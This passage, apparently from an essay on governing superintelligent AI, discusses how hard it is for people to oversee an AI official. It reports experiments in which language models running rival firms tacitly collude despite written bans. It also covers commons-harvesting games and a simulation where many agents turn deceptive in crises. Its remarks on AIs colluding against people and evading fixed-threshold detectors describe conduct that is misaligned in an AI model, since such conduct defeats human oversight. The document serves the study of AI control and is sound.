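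On legitimacy, Rost distinguishes reasoning that people can't yet inspect from reasoning that no human could follow even with full access. Better research tools might solve the first problem but not the second. He concedes that legitimacy would no longer need new theory if the only difficulty turns out to be a lack of tools.

His comparison with central banks shows why the failures may happen at the same time. Legislators who don't understand a bank's reasoning can still see whether inflation is on target, question its governor and eventually replace him. If one check is weak, the others can compensate. With a superintelligent official, these checks all depend on people's ability to judge its performance, so they could all weaken at once.

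That doesn't rule out every official role, because checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. An AI inspector might locate a hidden data centre through reasoning nobody can follow, but people could then visit the site to check. Rost similarly suggests limiting such an AI to areas where people can judge the results. This limit would allow some kinds of inspection, but probably not rulings on whether a member's share of the benefits is fair.

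### Would rival AI systems check one another?

Rost's analysis assumes a single AI, and he says that having several AIs with different objectives would change it, particularly on resilience and non-domination. A second system might notice manipulation that people would miss, and might have a reason to expose it. People would still have to decide which system to believe when the two disagreed. Using one system to check the other would fail if both did better by agreeing to keep quiet.

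In *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence*, Inoue applies Aristotle's classification of governments and expects a few competing AI powers to become an oligarchy that rules for its own benefit. Inoue has more hope for a network in which AI systems, people and companies depend on one another, because a collapse would hurt them all. The argument is purely conceptual. Interdependence also protects only those whom the others need, and AI systems might need electricity and chips but not most people.

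Mutual suspicion is a better reason to expect rivals to restrain one another. According to *Against Coercion*, AI systems would want a common legal order partly for protection from each other. Each would also have to worry that a rival might help it overpower people and then attack it. But the same legal order could help the systems make deals against people, who might not understand those deals. Self-interest could lead the systems to restrain one another or to collude against people, depending on which deals they could enforce and whether anyone would catch them.

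### Experiments with groups of AI agents

Simulated markets offer some evidence on this. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) put language models in charge of two firms that could each make the same two products. In each round, both firms chose how much of each product to make, and higher total output lowered the price. The firms could see past quantities, prices and profits but couldn't talk to each other. They could raise profits by dividing the market so that each specialised in one product. In 2024, Lin and colleagues had found that models learned to do this without being told to collude.

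Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues paired each of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash with itself and with the others, and ran 90 simulations under each of three conditions. The first had no rules against collusion, and the second added a written ban to each model's instructions.

The third used a "governance graph", a public map of the penalties for each violation and how firms could return to good standing. A simple program compared market data with fixed thresholds, and another applied the penalties. Firms first got a warning, then fines of 35 to 100 per cent of a round's profit, and in the worst cases a temporary suspension. A firm that returned to competitive behaviour could earn credits that reduced its fines.

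| Condition | Runs with severe collusion | Runs with strong or severe collusion | Average collusion score, from 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 50.0% | 71.1% | 3.10 |
| Written ban | 44.4% | 68.9% | 3.02 |
| Enforced penalties | 5.6% | 24.4% | 1.82 |

The written ban made little difference overall, and when GPT-5 Mini played against itself, the average score rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Alexander Hamilton's remark that a law without a penalty is only advice seems to apply to these models too. Penalties deter a selfish firm if the chance of detection multiplied by the expected penalty is at least as large as the gain from colluding. If collusion earns an extra 100 a round and the chance of detection is one in four, the penalty must be at least 400.

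Using models from different developers didn't prevent collusion. Without rules, mixed pairs averaged a score of 3.22, compared with 2.98 for pairs of the same model. That difference is too small to show that mixed pairs collude more, but the result doesn't support the hope that models will restrain one another simply because they are different.

The penalties may not have reduced collusion as much as the results suggest, because the program punished firms for the same patterns of specialisation and concentration that the researchers used to measure it. The models may have learned to avoid those patterns while colluding in some other way. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that fixed thresholds make this more likely. Total profits fell by about 16 per cent, which suggests that behaviour did change, though the fines may account for part of the fall.

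Other experiments test whether agents can restrain themselves without an outside enforcer. In GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, agents share a resource such as a lake of fish. *Theory of Scene* (2026) gives the rules for the lake, which holds up to 100 units. Each round, the agents take what they want, and whatever remains doubles, up to that limit. The lake collapses if it falls below 5 units, and a game lasts at most 12 rounds.

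If five agents each take 10 units per round, the lake recovers fully every time, and each agent gets 120 units over the whole game. If one agent takes 20 while the others still take 10, the lake shrinks to 80, then 40, and collapses in the third round. The greedy agent gets at most 60 units, so even a selfish agent should restrain itself if it can think a few rounds ahead.

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of models in 2024 could sustain a shared resource in a harvesting game, mostly because the others reasoned badly about the long-term effects of their harvests. Larger models did better, according to *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026). That paper also adds leaders to the game and finds that leaders considerably affect whether a group manages its resource well.

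Newer versions change other conditions. *Theory of Scene* removes the discussions between rounds, so agents have to coordinate using only past harvests. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies how relationships between agents affect their cooperation, using teams of three and five agents, each team running on a single model. Better reasoning alone may not solve the problem. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) cites a study that, according to its title, found that reasoning models become free-riders in public goods games.

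These games differ greatly from a federation. The agents can't copy themselves, leave, hide a harvest or tamper with the rules, and the researchers tell them what to maximise. The models are also weaker than today's best. The market experiment still gives good reason to doubt that written instructions alone will stop AI systems from colluding. It is weaker evidence that penalties will work, because a more capable system might find ways to avoid detection.

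Agents could also act together outside such games. If a union counted a thousand agents built on one model as independent voters, and most of them then joined an unauthorised effort, the union would have misjudged who held power.

### A separation of powers for agents

Ruan proposes dividing authority among agents to deal with collusion and unchecked errors. At present, one agent often plans a task, carries it out and judges whether it has succeeded, which Ruan calls a "Logic Monopoly". In the proposed system, one branch would define the task and its limits, another would carry it out on protected hardware, and a third would check the result before anyone could use it. Disputes would go to a collectively run tribunal. Programs on a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter, would enforce the rules. Agents would also put up a deposit, which they would lose for misconduct.

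Ruan's evidence is stronger on the problem than on the remedy. It includes a simulated economy in which 31.4 per cent of agents became deceptive during crises and accumulated wealth much faster than honest ones. The main example of the remedy is a design walkthrough of a cross-border financial settlement, which shows how the parts of the proposed system should fit together but not how agents would behave under pressure. The working paper has not been peer reviewed, and Ruan works for the foundation whose digital token the system would use.

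The closest test is the market experiment, which kept the rules, the detector and the enforcer separate from the firms. But the detector and enforcer were simple programs with nothing to gain from helping a firm. If AI agents did those jobs, copies of one model might hold office in all three branches, which would then be formally separate but not independent. Using different models might not solve this, since the mixed pairs in the experiment divided markets about as readily as the other pairs.

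Madison also wanted officials to have a personal motive for resisting one another. A union could reward a checking agent for each violation it reports, but the agent would then have a reason to invent violations. To deter this, human auditors could investigate a random sample of its reports. If each false report earned the agent 10 points and the penalty for a proven one was 500, checking slightly more than 2 per cent of the reports would make lying unprofitable, as long as the auditors could recognise false reports.
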